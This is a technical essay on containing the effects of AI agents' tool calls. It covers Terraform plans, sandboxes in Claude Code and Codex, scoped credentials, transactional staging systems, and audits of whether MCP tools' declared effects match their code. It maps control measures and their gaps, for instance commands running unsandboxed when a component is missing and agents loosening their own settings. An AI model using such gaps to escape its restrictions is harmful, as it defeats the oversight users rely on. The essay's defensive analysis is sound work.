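A plan would be of little use if the provider could ignore it, so HashiCorp's document on the change lifecycle sets out what each provider must do. Terraform checks some of these requirements on every run.

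The provider plans each change twice. It makes the first plan before the user sees anything, when some settings may depend on resources that don't exist yet. After the user approves, Terraform works through the resources in order of dependency. When it reaches a given resource, the settings it depends on are known, and Terraform asks the provider for a second, more complete plan before letting it make the change. This gives Terraform two occasions to compare results:

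| When | What has to hold | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| After the second plan | The action and all known values match the first plan, though unknown values may have become known | Terraform stops before it changes this resource |
| After the change | All known values match the second plan, and no value is still unknown | Terraform reports an error, but the change has already happened |

Suppose a user asks for a maximum of 5 servers, the plan shows 5, and the cloud service sets the maximum to 12 because of an internal rule. Terraform reports that the provider "produced inconsistent result after apply" and identifies this as a bug in the provider. The user learns about the problem only after the service has set the maximum to 12. Even when Terraform catches a mismatch at the second plan, it may have changed other resources earlier in the run, and it doesn't undo those changes.

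The error doesn't always mean that the plan was wrong. According to HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply*, it often occurs because the cloud service is slow to show a resource that the provider has just created. The lack of an error isn't strong evidence that the plan was right, either. Many providers use an older development kit that HashiCorp wrote before it tightened the rules. According to HashiCorp's *Data Consistency Errors*, when one of these providers breaks a rule, Terraform by default only writes a warning to its log, and most users don't have logging turned on. Sometimes an error then appears in a different provider whose resource uses the wrong value, and users report the bug to the wrong developers.

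Terraform also can't check the requirement in HashiCorp's *Resource Lifecycle* that a provider make the planned changes "and do nothing else". It only compares the planned attributes with the attributes that the provider reports afterwards. Both comparisons would succeed if the provider also opened a port in the firewall without reporting it, or if it reported that it had encrypted the database when it hadn't. The checks are good at catching honest mistakes about attributes, but they depend on what the provider reports.

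### A plan as a summary of the new state

Terraform's plans summarise values much as abstract interpretation does. A known value in a plan covers only itself, while an unknown value covers every value of its type and so is the ⊤ of that type. Prefixes and numeric ranges fall between these two, and an analyser might use the same kinds of summary for file paths and counters. Terraform also computes with these summaries, so appending an unknown address to `https://` produces an unknown string with that known prefix.

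Let P₁ and P₂ be the first and second plans for a resource, n its new state, and γ(P) the set of states that a plan P allows. The provider has to ensure that

n ∈ γ(P₂) and γ(P₂) ⊆ γ(P₁)

The second plan may therefore be more precise than the first, but it must not allow anything the first ruled out. It follows that the real outcome n is in γ(P₁), the set of outcomes the user approved by approving the first plan.

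An analyser derives its summary from the code that makes the change. A provider's author writes the planning code separately, and nothing proves that the two agree, but the author can use knowledge that no analyser could find in the provider's code, such as that AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place. The plan also starts from the state that the refresh found, whereas a static analysis has to cover every possible starting state. This makes plans much more precise, but it also means that a plan can become outdated before anyone applies it.

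A plan also covers only the attributes of resources that Terraform manages. Yang and colleagues point out that a subnet somebody created through the AWS website is invisible to Terraform, because it isn't in the state file. Database rows and downtime aren't attributes either, so if AWS has to take a database offline to move it to a larger machine, the plan would show only the new machine size. "1 to change" therefore doesn't mean that nothing else in the company will be affected.

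### Previews in other systems

Other infrastructure tools offer previews that ask for different amounts of work from the people who extend them.

Kubernetes runs applications in containers across many machines. In a server-side dry run, its central server processes a request as usual, fills in defaults, checks the result and returns the object it would have stored, but doesn't store it. This may involve admission webhooks, outside services that can alter or reject a request. A dry run could therefore have a real effect if a webhook changed something itself, for example by reserving an address in another system. For this reason, Kubernetes requires each webhook to declare its side effects. The current version of the interface accepts only two values, `None` and `NoneOnDryRun`. `NoneOnDryRun` declares that the webhook checks whether a request is a dry run and, if so, changes nothing. Kubernetes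 doesn't verify either declaration. The dry run also leaves out whatever Kubernetes would do after storing the object, such as starting containers.

CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code service, offers previews called change sets. A change set lists the resources CloudFormation would add, modify or remove, and whether each modification requires a replacement. If that depends on a value that isn't known yet, the change set marks the replacement as "Conditional". Terraform's format has no such option, so its providers have to assume that the resource will be replaced.

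Ansible configures machines by running a list of tasks on them, each of which uses a module such as "install a package". In check mode, a module reports whether it would change anything, without changing the machine. Ansible has no general placeholder for the results of changes it hasn't made, so if one task installs a web server and the next starts it, the second may fail in check mode because the web server isn't there.

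| Who writes the extension | What they have to implement | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a Terraform provider | A list of settings that force replacement, and code that predicts other values | The current framework marks values that the provider chooses as unknown |
| Author of a Kubernetes webhook | A declaration of side effects, and code to suppress them in a dry run | Kubernetes refuses to register a webhook without the declaration |
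| Author of a CloudFormation resource type | A list of properties that force replacement | The change set shows an ordinary modification |
| Author of an Ansible module | Code that works out the change without making it | Ansible skips the task in check mode |

The last column matters most for tools of mixed quality, such as those an agent might find on a public server. Terraform's provider framework has a cautious default, since a provider whose author makes no predictions produces a vague plan rather than a wrong one. HashiCorp explains that the provider can then fill in the values it knows. Ansible's default is riskier because a reader may mistake a skipped task for one that changes nothing.

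### A plan for an ordinary tool call

Nothing about this approach is specific to infrastructure. The author of `archive_logs` could split it into two tools, one that makes a plan and one that carries it out:

```text
plan_archive(dir="/srv/app/tmp")
    delete  /srv/app/tmp/web-0914.log
    delete  /srv/app/tmp/web-0921.log
    create  /srv/archive/web-0914.log.gz   size: known after apply
    create  /srv/archive/web-0921.log.gz   size: known after apply
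    plan:   7f3a

apply_archive(plan="7f3a")
```

The second tool, `apply_archive`, takes the plan as input instead of the directory, so if a third log turns thirty days old while the user is reading the plan, the tool leaves it alone. A `dry_run` flag wouldn't guarantee this, because the real call would search the directory again and might delete all three logs. Terraform makes the same distinction. A user can save a plan to a file and have Terraform apply that file, or make a speculative plan only to preview the changes. HashiCorp advises anyone who has reviewed a speculative plan to check the final one too.

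Producing a plan takes more work than filling in four annotations. Plans are most useful when a call's effects depend on state that the caller can't see, such as which files a search will select for deletion. A plan to send an email would mostly repeat the call's arguments. If `archive_logs` ran a command from a configuration file, as the shell version did, its plan could list the tool's own deletions but would have to describe the command's effects as unknown. The host still has to trust the server, since the same company wrote both tools.

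### How agents use plans now

AI agents already write a good deal of infrastructure code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, from 49,241 GitHub repositories. The number with signs of an agent's involvement rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total. Developers' accounts had opened most of these requests, and only traces in the commits revealed the agent.

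The agents' changes were also larger. When a developer submitted an agent's work, the median change was 302 lines, compared with 71 for changes with no sign of an agent. Within the same repository, projects merged the agents' requests 4.0 percentage points less often than human requests. Across all projects, the merge rate was higher for agent work submitted by developers (87.4%) than for human requests (78.9%), because agents were more common in projects that accept most changes.

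Barrak and colleagues also estimated that 8.5% of changes by humans might destroy or replace a resource that holds data, compared with 4.5% for agents whose work a developer submitted and 1.6% for agents that openly identified themselves. Agents may therefore be no more destructive than people, but the evidence is weak. A language model labeled the changes, and the sample the researchers used to check its labels contained only three destructive changes, so they call the result tentative. The model also judged the edited text, not a plan. A reader can't tell from the text `storage_encrypted = true` whether the database already exists or whether AWS would have to replace it, but a plan would show both. About a quarter of the agents' migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data, compared with 2.5% of their changes that created something new.

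Plans can also help an agent check its own work. Yang and colleagues built NSync to handle changes engineers make outside Terraform, such as urgent fixes. Terraform would reverse such a change to a managed resource on its next run, because the configuration doesn't include it. NSync reads the cloud's log of requests, infers what the engineer was trying to do and edits the configuration to match. It can't test an edit on live infrastructure, so it checks its work with read-only tools such as syntax checkers and previews of the changes Terraform would make.

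In 372 test cases based on five real projects, NSync produced a correct edit within three attempts 97% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. On the first attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. NSync also has a memory of earlier repairs and special tools for finding the relevant code, so the comparison doesn't show how much the previews contributed. Yang and colleagues note that the previews can't fully check changes to resources that Terraform doesn't manage yet.

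HashiCorp offers an MCP server that gives agents access to Terraform. Its *Security model for Terraform MCP server* advises users to "always validate before doing any write changes" and to review the model's output before applying it. It also excludes from its threat model both weaknesses in the AI model and the security of any infrastructure the model's output creates. The user or the host therefore has to make sure the review happens.

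A host can enforce this inspection without relying on the agent to follow instructions. It can let the agent write configurations and request plans, but allow only a pipeline to apply them, after checking them against the organisation's rules. Routine plans could then go ahead automatically, and a person would have to review only those that break a rule. This matters more with agents than with human engineers, because agents propose larger changes and more of them every month.

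The pipeline should also remove secrets from what it returns to the agent. HashiCorp warns that a saved plan file contains passwords and other secrets in readable form, even when Terraform hides them on the screen. The JSON format marks sensitive values, so the pipeline can remove them and still return the reason it rejected the plan. For `orders`, the agent would learn that `storage_encrypted` forces a replacement. It could then propose an alternative, such as restoring an encrypted copy of a backup to a new database and deleting the old database only after someone has checked the new one.

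## The case for restricting effects instead of predicting them

A host that uses a declaration, analysis or plan to predict what a tool will do has to trust whoever produced it. Some engineers would rather restrict what the tool can do. Suppose `archive_logs` runs on the user's machine in a process that can write only to `/srv/app/tmp` and `/srv/archive` and has no network connection. It can't delete the billing logs or send them anywhere, whatever its code contains.

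This avoids two problems that made the analysis of the shell script fail. The hook at the end of that script can still run any command, but the command can change only those two directories. A link from `/srv/app/tmp` to `/srv/billing` would no longer endanger the billing logs, as long as the operating system checks where a path leads.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers wrote in a March 2026 post that making sure a tool can't leak data is "a job for network controls or sandboxing, not a boolean hint". They also reported that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmation dialogs as friction and rely on sandboxing, while companies tend to want more annotations.

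### A bound that holds for any code

Let A be the set of effects a tool attempts while it runs, and G the set of effects its permissions allow. If something blocks every attempt outside G, the effects that actually occur are

E = A ∩ G, and therefore E ⊆ G

The inclusion holds for every A, so it doesn't depend on the tool's code. A predicted bound needs evidence about each tool, but this bound needs evidence about the enforcement, which can be the same for hundreds of tools.

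The condition is hard to meet, though, because every route by which the tool could change something has to pass through a check, and the tool must not be able to edit its own permissions. The bound covers only direct effects. If the tool writes a file to `/srv/archive` and a backup program copies that file to another company's server overnight, G doesn't include the copy, even though it is a consequence of the call.

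Blocking an effect can also leave a job half done. If the process could write to `/srv/archive` but not to `/srv/app/tmp`, `archive_logs` would create the compressed copies and then fail to delete the originals.

### Sandboxes in coding agents

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a program can reach. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both include one for the shell commands the agent runs. On macOS they use the built-in Seatbelt, and on Linux they use bubblewrap, a program that gives a process a restricted view of the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts.

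The documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* give these default settings:

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds | The current workspace, including temporary directories |
| Network access | None until someone approves a domain | None |
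| What stays read-only inside those directories | Claude Code's settings, Git hooks and shell start-up files, among others | Codex's settings and the Git directory |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

The read-only entries keep an agent from loosening its own restrictions. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings could give the agent more permissions, so the sandbox blocks such edits even if the user has allowed writes to the whole directory.

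Claude Code checks a command's text against permission rules before running it. The sandbox restricts the process while it runs, so Anthropic says the restrictions hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Claude Code can therefore run sandboxed commands without asking the user about each one.

Claude Code's own file tools run outside the sandbox, and so do MCP servers on the user's machine, which have the user's full access. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. To restrict a local MCP server that offers `archive_logs`, the user would have to run the server or the whole agent in a container, in a virtual machine, or through a separate sandboxing program that Anthropic provides. In its comparison of these options, Anthropic warns that isolation reduces the damage from a breach but doesn't eliminate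 the risk. Any set-up with network access can leak data that the agent can read.

### Credentials for remote services

A sandbox on the user's machine can't limit what another company's server does after it receives a request. The service can, because it checks the request's credential to decide what the request may do. If the agent's credential for a calendar allows only reading, then no call made with it can move a meeting, provided the service checks properly. Here G is the set of effects the credential allows, and the service enforces it.

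*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of Model Context Protocol (MCP) security, recommends credentials that expire quickly. It also describes a scheme that gives each tool a token granting only specific rights, such as read-only access. Under MCP's authorization rules, a server should tell the host which permissions a resource requires, so that the host doesn't ask for more.

The agent doesn't need to hold a credential to use it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues narrower credentials for use inside it. On the user's own machine, Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a password. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the real password only in requests to approved destinations, so the command can use the password but can't copy it.

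A restriction enforced by a service works only if the service checks authorization properly, and many MCP servers don't. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that each server has to implement its own authorization, because MCP has no central permission system like Android's. Some servers check nothing. Many others authorize once and store the result without recording which agent asked, so a second agent could use access that the user meant for the first. Fewer servers require a new caller to obtain its own authorization.

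Hosts also tend to give agents more tools than they need. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offers over 90 tools, and most hosts have no easy way to limit an agent to a safe subset. Almost all hosts enable new tools automatically, so if an update added a tool called `delete_repository`, agents could call it before anyone had approved it. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, but according to the MCP maintainers, only about 17% of users use it.

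### Holding effects back until the task is finished

Sandboxes and credentials allow or block each effect at the moment the tool attempts it. With staging, the host can look at the effects of several calls together before it decides.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system of this kind. Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and treats each task as a transaction, a group of changes that it accepts or rejects together:

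1. File changes go to a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent's later calls see these changes, but nobody else does.
2. Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox.
3. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce which later ones.
4. At the end, Cordon checks everything against a policy. It then applies the file changes and sends the messages, or discards them all.

The third step catches problems that don't show up in any single call. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Each action is reasonable on its own, but the message derives from the logs containing the key, so Cordon can hold it back even if the key no longer appears word for word.

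For a local version of `archive_logs`, the shadow copy would also work as a plan. The tool would delete the two logs in the copy, and the host could read the list of deletions before applying them to the real files. Unlike a Terraform provider's plan, this list comes from running the tool's own code, so there is no separate planning code that might not match the tool's behavior.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which they built by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent's harmful effects went through in all 45. Stand-ins for the existing defences stopped 14 in advance and detected another 5 too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon's rules address all five risks, so the result shows that the rules work but doesn't measure how many unforeseen problems they would catch. Cordon didn't reduce success on ordinary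 tasks. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, agents scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% either way on the other.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, treat effects differently depending on whether anyone can undo or delay them:

| Kind of effect | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the task succeeds | If the task is abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
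| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | Happens immediately | Stays | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Waits | Happens | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | Waits | Happens | Atomix discards it |

The agent receives an acknowledgement that an email is queued, so it can continue with the task. But the hotel sees the reservation immediately. Atomix can cancel the reservation later, perhaps for a fee, but doesn't prevent it.

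Atomix also coordinates agents that work on the same things. Each transaction T has a number e(T), which gives its place in the order, and a footprint R(T). Each resource r has a marker, frontier(r), which reaches a number only when all transactions with lower numbers have finished with that resource. T can become final only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Suppose transaction 5 cancels a shop order while transaction 6 tries to change its delivery address. Transaction 6 must wait for transaction 5 to finish. Atomix then detects that the order has changed since transaction 6 read it, so it abandons transaction 6 and retries it, this time reading the order as cancelled.

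Mohammadi and colleagues tested how irreversible effects were handled in 500 trials. In each trial, a task failed in one of five ways, and its email should not have gone out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo earlier steps after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email misclassified | 300 |

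Atomix also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods matched it, but they needed about 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. On a customer-service benchmark with faults in 30% of tool calls, agents using Atomix completed 57% of tasks without leaving duplicate or unwanted effects. Returning to a saved state worked about as well, at 53%, and no other method exceeded 7%.

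### What restrictions can't do

Permissions usually name a resource and an operation, not an amount or a purpose, so a tool allowed to delete old rows from a database can normally delete all of them. In the notation used earlier, E ⊆ G may hold while G is much larger than W, the set of effects the user would accept. Finer permissions help a little, since a database can let a tool add rows but not delete them. But a tool that corrects addresses needs permission to change them, and that permission also lets it blank every address.

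Staging can narrow the bound further. In one of Cordon's test cases, a cleanup command deletes many files in a directory where it has permission to delete them. A sandbox would allow this, but Cordon counts the deletions in the shadow copy and rejects them because they exceed a limit. But somebody had to choose that limit, and a legitimate cleanup might exceed it too.

Staging is much less useful when a remote server does the work. If `archive_logs` runs on another company's machine, the host can delay the request but can't make a shadow copy of that company's disk, so the delay gives it no new information about what the server will delete. Cordon rejects calls whose effects it can't describe, or records them as outside its protection. If the host sends several irreversible requests to different services, neither Cordon nor Atomix can guarantee that either all of them take effect or none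 do.

In some tasks, the host also can't delay every effect until the end. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that negotiates for a user and has to send an offer to find out how the other side responds. The host could hold the offer until it has checked everything the agent has done so far, but not until the task is finished, because the rest of the task depends on the response.

### Choosing the permissions

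Someone also has to decide what G should contain, which requires estimating what the tool needs to do. For example, the configuration that OpenAI (2026) published for its own staff's use of Codex lets the agent write to a development folder, contact a short list of domains, and run certain commands outside the sandbox without approval. The justification for one of these rules is "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI." This is an effect declaration written by OpenAI instead of the tool's author. Codex also uses the declarations that tools supply, since it always asks for approval before calling an MCP tool annotated as destructive.

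The damage a false declaration can do depends on how the host uses it. *AgentBound* (2025) uses declarations to set limits: each MCP server comes with a list of the permissions it needs, and the system runs the server in a container that grants only those. If the author of `archive_logs` left the deletions off the list, they would fail, so the tool would be broken but the user would still have the logs. If the author listed more permissions than the tool needs, the limits would only be looser.

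Atomix's developers write a small adapter for each tool that states what the tool touches and whether its effects are reversible. Atomix uses these declarations to decide how to treat each effect, so mistakes are more dangerous. That is why most of the misclassified emails were sent. In another test, adapters that named too few resources led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials, while adapters that named too many led to none. Cordon needs similar descriptions of what each tool reads and changes.

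Restriction limits the damage a wrong prediction can do, though it doesn't remove the need for prediction. The Steam updater that deleted every file its user could delete would have destroyed only the Steam directory if it could have written only there. A coarse bound that the operating system enforces protects better against such accidents than a precise bound that may be false.

A host can also combine prediction with restriction. Let B be a predicted bound, taken from a declaration, an analysis or a plan. If B is sound, the effects lie in B ∩ G, which may be a very precise bound, and if B is wrong, they still lie in G. For a local `archive_logs`, B might list the two logs that the tool will delete, which helps the user decide whether to run it. If the list is wrong, the user can lose at most the contents of two directories, which they can back up before running the tool.

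## Do tools do what they declare?

A host can't sandbox a tool that runs on someone else's server, so if it skips the confirmation dialog because the server declares the tool harmless, it is relying on that declaration being true. In 2026, several research groups measured how many tools declare anything about their effects and how well tools' descriptions match their code.

### How many tools have hints

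Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026, when it listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out the 9,454 with no remote address, because testing those would have meant running strangers' code, and asked the other 9,234 for their lists of tools. Of these, 4,838 returned tools, 98,291 in total, and nearly all the rest failed to connect.

At first sight, hints are common: 74.0% of the tools have at least one. But a single publisher supplies 45.0% of the tools, from 1,274 servers, and fills in all four hints on every one. The picture changes a lot without it:

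| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Marked read-only, with `destructiveHint` also set | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| `destructiveHint: true` on a tool not marked read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Much of the apparent coverage comes from one publisher's template. The most common combination of hints (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when that publisher's tools are excluded. Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but the hint is meaningful only for tools that change something, so it applies to only 12.9%.

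A hint's accuracy matters most when the hint relaxes MCP's cautious defaults by marking a tool as read-only or non-destructive. The census figures imply that at least 62% of the tools have such a hint, or 34% without the largest publisher. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any tools or read any code, so they couldn't check whether these hints are true.

Servers that run on the user's machine have fewer hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 such servers at random from those published as JavaScript packages. Only 195 of them started. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers. On every server with tools, either all of the tools had annotations or none did. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes another sample, in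 which only 325 of 1,856 tools had annotations. The measured share of tools with hints therefore depends heavily on which servers are in the sample.

### Comparing descriptions with code

Checking whether a declaration is true requires the tool's code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 2,214 servers written in Python whose code is public. They call a tool inconsistent if

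Φ_claimed ≠ Φ_actual or Ψ_actual ⊈ Ψ_claimed

where Φ is what the tool does for its user and Ψ is its set of effects on its environment. The second condition is the definition of an unsound bound: the tool has an effect outside the set it claims. The first covers much more. A tool that promises to search local and cloud files but searches only local ones is inconsistent, even though it has no unexpected effects.

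The claims come from the tool's name, parameters and description, which are what the model sees when it chooses a tool. They don't include MCP's true-or-false hints, so the study tests only declarations written in English.

The servers had 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had both a description and code that the researchers could compare. Most of the others had no description. The researchers' checker found 1,907 tools whose descriptions were inconsistent with their code, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those it could audit. These tools were on 775 servers, or 35% of the total. If that rate held for the servers people install, someone who installed three unrelated servers would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one inconsistent tool.

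The largest group of inconsistencies, 35.4%, consists of tools whose descriptions include something their code doesn't do. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8%, or about 470 tools, a little under 3% of those audited. The true share is probably higher, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool once, under its main fault, and some tools that do more than described also have undeclared side effects.

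Three of the cases they inspected by hand show how different these faults can be:

- A tool for trading on an exchange promises to ask for the user's explicit approval before it submits an order. The code submits the order straight away.
- A tool offers to convert a local PDF file to text. The code uploads the file to an outside company's service, which does the conversion.
- A tool offers to save generated server code to a file. It does so, but also changes the file's permissions so that anyone on the machine can run it.

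MCP's four hints would have helped with only some of this. An accurate `openWorldHint: true` on the PDF converter would have shown that it contacts something outside, but not that it sends the whole document. No hint covers whether a tool asks for approval. The third tool's author could in good faith mark it as neither read-only nor destructive, and the user still wouldn't know about the permissions.

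A tool's description can be wrong even when its author is honest. Shi and colleagues point out that code often changes while its description stays the same, and that some descriptions list features the developer planned but never wrote. MCP's Python library can also automatically use a comment in the code as the tool's description, and the programmer may have written that comment for other programmers.

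### Two opposed questions

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to check 17,030 tools, too many to read by hand. For each tool, it collects the main function, the project's own functions called from it (up to three levels deep), and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions. It then gives all this to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the tool's description, and asks whether the code matches the description.

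The model tends to agree when asked to confirm that a description and its code are consistent, unless the mismatch is obvious, but it also tends to find an inconsistency when asked to look for one. DCIChecker therefore asks both questions. If the answers differ, including over the type of inconsistency, DCIChecker gives the model both sets of reasons in a third prompt and has it decide.

The researchers tested the three versions on 400 real tools, of which people had judged 197 to be inconsistent. Precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the checker flagged. The last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall percentages.

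| Version | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are they consistent?" | 95.88% | 47.21% | 4 | 104 |
| "Are they inconsistent?" | 78.80% | 100% | 53 | 0 |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% | 8 | 5 |

Asking only the first question would have missed more than half of the inconsistent tools. The model had to arbitrate in 153 of the 400 cases, more than a third.

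The combined version is clearly best for measuring how common the problem is. The suspicious question alone might be better for deciding whether a host can skip the confirmation dialog, because it missed none of the inconsistent tools in this sample, though it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the consistent ones.

### How far to trust the checker

Collecting the code is ordinary program analysis, but a language model makes every judgement after that. It has to decide what a description implies, and the arbitration prompt also requires it to separate real violations from trivial ones. Readers could disagree, for example, about whether "archives old logs" discloses that `archive_logs` deletes the originals. Some would take archiving to mean moving the files, while others would expect the originals to remain. A count of inconsistent tools depends on many decisions like this.

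To validate the verdicts, two of the researchers independently reviewed the 400 real tools, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. They found eight false alarms and five misses. They also tested the checker on 280 deliberately inconsistent examples, which a model wrote and a person narrowed to the best versions. The checker caught 263 of them. It did worst on vague descriptions, catching 26 of 40.

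The 97.46% recall is too high for the survey as a whole, however. The 400 tools were sampled at random from the checker's results, half from those it had flagged and half from those it had passed, but in the full survey it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools in the sample were inconsistent. At that rate, 2.5%, the checker would have missed about 380 of the 15,123 tools it passed. Allowing for false alarms too, the real total would be about 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those audited, and the checker would have found about 83% of them. Five misses are too few for a precise estimate, so the number missed could easily be half or twice as large.

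The human review also doesn't prove that the tools have the effects in question, because nobody ran them. The checker doesn't examine all the code. At the three-level limit, 4.7% of the remaining calls led to more of the project's own functions and 43.3% led to outside libraries. The checker can only account for a library function that deletes a file if the function is on its list of sensitive operations or the model recognises what it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and a current model would probably recognise more of these functions.

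*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit, covered more servers with a cruder method. It also used language models, comparing the documentation of 10,240 servers with their code. In 1,393 of them, or about 13%, the documentation covered less than 80% of what the code could do. One server was described as a read-only connection to GitHub but contained a function that changes users' information.

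These results are weaker evidence about tool calls. Li and colleagues read each server's general documentation, and a function missing from a README might still appear in the list of tools the host receives. Shi and colleagues rebuilt Li and colleagues' method and ran it on their own sample, where it found only 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools.

### Are the hints themselves true?

In November 2026, Yao, Yang and colleagues published the closest thing to a test of the hints, *When Neither Side Confirms*. They took 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and used rules to pick out possibly destructive tools, mostly by their names and annotations. Two language models from different companies read the code of 366 of these tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive.

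After weighting the sample to represent the registry, Yao and colleagues found that 5.4% of the destructive tools were marked read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. But the rules had missed many destructive tools, and including them raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

Leaving out the warning is far more common. An estimated 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step. The omission matters less if the host follows MCP's defaults, which treat an unlabeled tool as destructive, but a false "read-only" label overrides those defaults.

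Some of the 5.4% may come from different definitions of "destructive". Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, whereas under MCP's definition an honest author could mark an email tool as non-destructive. The models also applied the "destructive" label rather broadly. Two people checked 60 of the tools and were sure about 56. Their labels differed from the models' on five, and each time the models had labeled as destructive something the people thought was reversible or harmless.

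A host would benefit more from knowing what share of the tools declared safe are destructive. Nobody has published that figure, but it can be roughly estimated. In 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues examined in full, about a fifth of the tools were destructive. If about a tenth of those are declared safe, and if between 34% and 62% of all tools are declared safe, as the census implies, then about 3% to 6% of the tools declared safe are destructive. This estimate combines figures from different samples, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

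All of these audits are based on reading code, and no published study seems to have run a large number of working servers and compared their hints with what changed. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes how to do this by recording what a tool does when it runs and reporting any effect missing from its description, such as an undeclared network connection. A policy can then block the tool or only warn the user. *SkillProbe* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agent skills, using their documentation and code. It distinguishes undeclared behavior, which would make a declared bound unsound, from declared behavior that the skill doesn't have.

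### Tools that change after someone has checked them

A declaration that was true when someone reviewed it may not stay true. A developer could shorten the waiting period in `archive_logs` from thirty days to seven without changing the tool's definition, and the next call would delete three more weeks of logs.

This wouldn't show up in the official registry, which doesn't store servers' tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 versions of the 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026, but could compare only what the registry does store, such as each server's description, packages and internet address.

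Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. In 40.6%, the change was "silent", meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Many of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which may well have been improvements. The 370 servers that kept their names but moved to a different internet host are more worrying, because anyone who had already installed one could be sending requests to a new machine without any notice from the protocol. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

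Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found much less change. Of the 19,099 servers followed over 89 days, only 3.3% had changed their description after 30 days. The results differ partly because Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with a single version and cover up to eleven months. The 3,242 servers that changed their descriptions in Kraishan's data are 36% of those with several versions but 15% of the whole registry.

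Neither study observed what the tools did. A company that runs a remote server can replace its code at any time without publishing a new version, so the true rate of change in tools' behaviour is unknown.

### Does it help to trust only some servers?

These measurements all come from public servers, and a company's internal tools could be much better. The figures therefore don't refute the Model Context Protocol maintainers' view that only hints from trusted servers should drive policy.

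Shi and colleagues' results give the argument some support, because 183 servers, about 8% of the total, had 60% of the inconsistent tools. A host that could identify and exclude those servers would avoid most of the inconsistent tools.

It's hard to tell from a server's category or popularity whether its documentation matches its code. In Li and colleagues' audit, the documentation fully matched the code for only 17 of the 41 "Official" servers, a lower rate than for servers overall. None of the 19 servers with at least 10,000 GitHub stars had a severe mismatch, but only four matched fully, and full matches were most common among the least popular servers. Larger servers have more functions to document, which may explain part of this.

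The maintainers acknowledge that most hosts treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it. On those hosts, any server in these studies counts as trusted once a user installs it.

An honest server author can still declare a tool's behavior incorrectly, and many of the faults that Shi and colleagues describe are honest mistakes. For an internal tool, a company can compare the declaration with the code at every release and run only the version it checked. It can then rely on the declaration to skip a confirmation dialog. A host that calls another company's server can't do this check, so it has to treat "read-only" as a claim that is probably true but occasionally very wrong. Such a claim is good enough for deciding which tool to try first, but not for letting a tool run without confirmation on files the user can't replace.

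## How far can any analysis bound an arbitrary tool?

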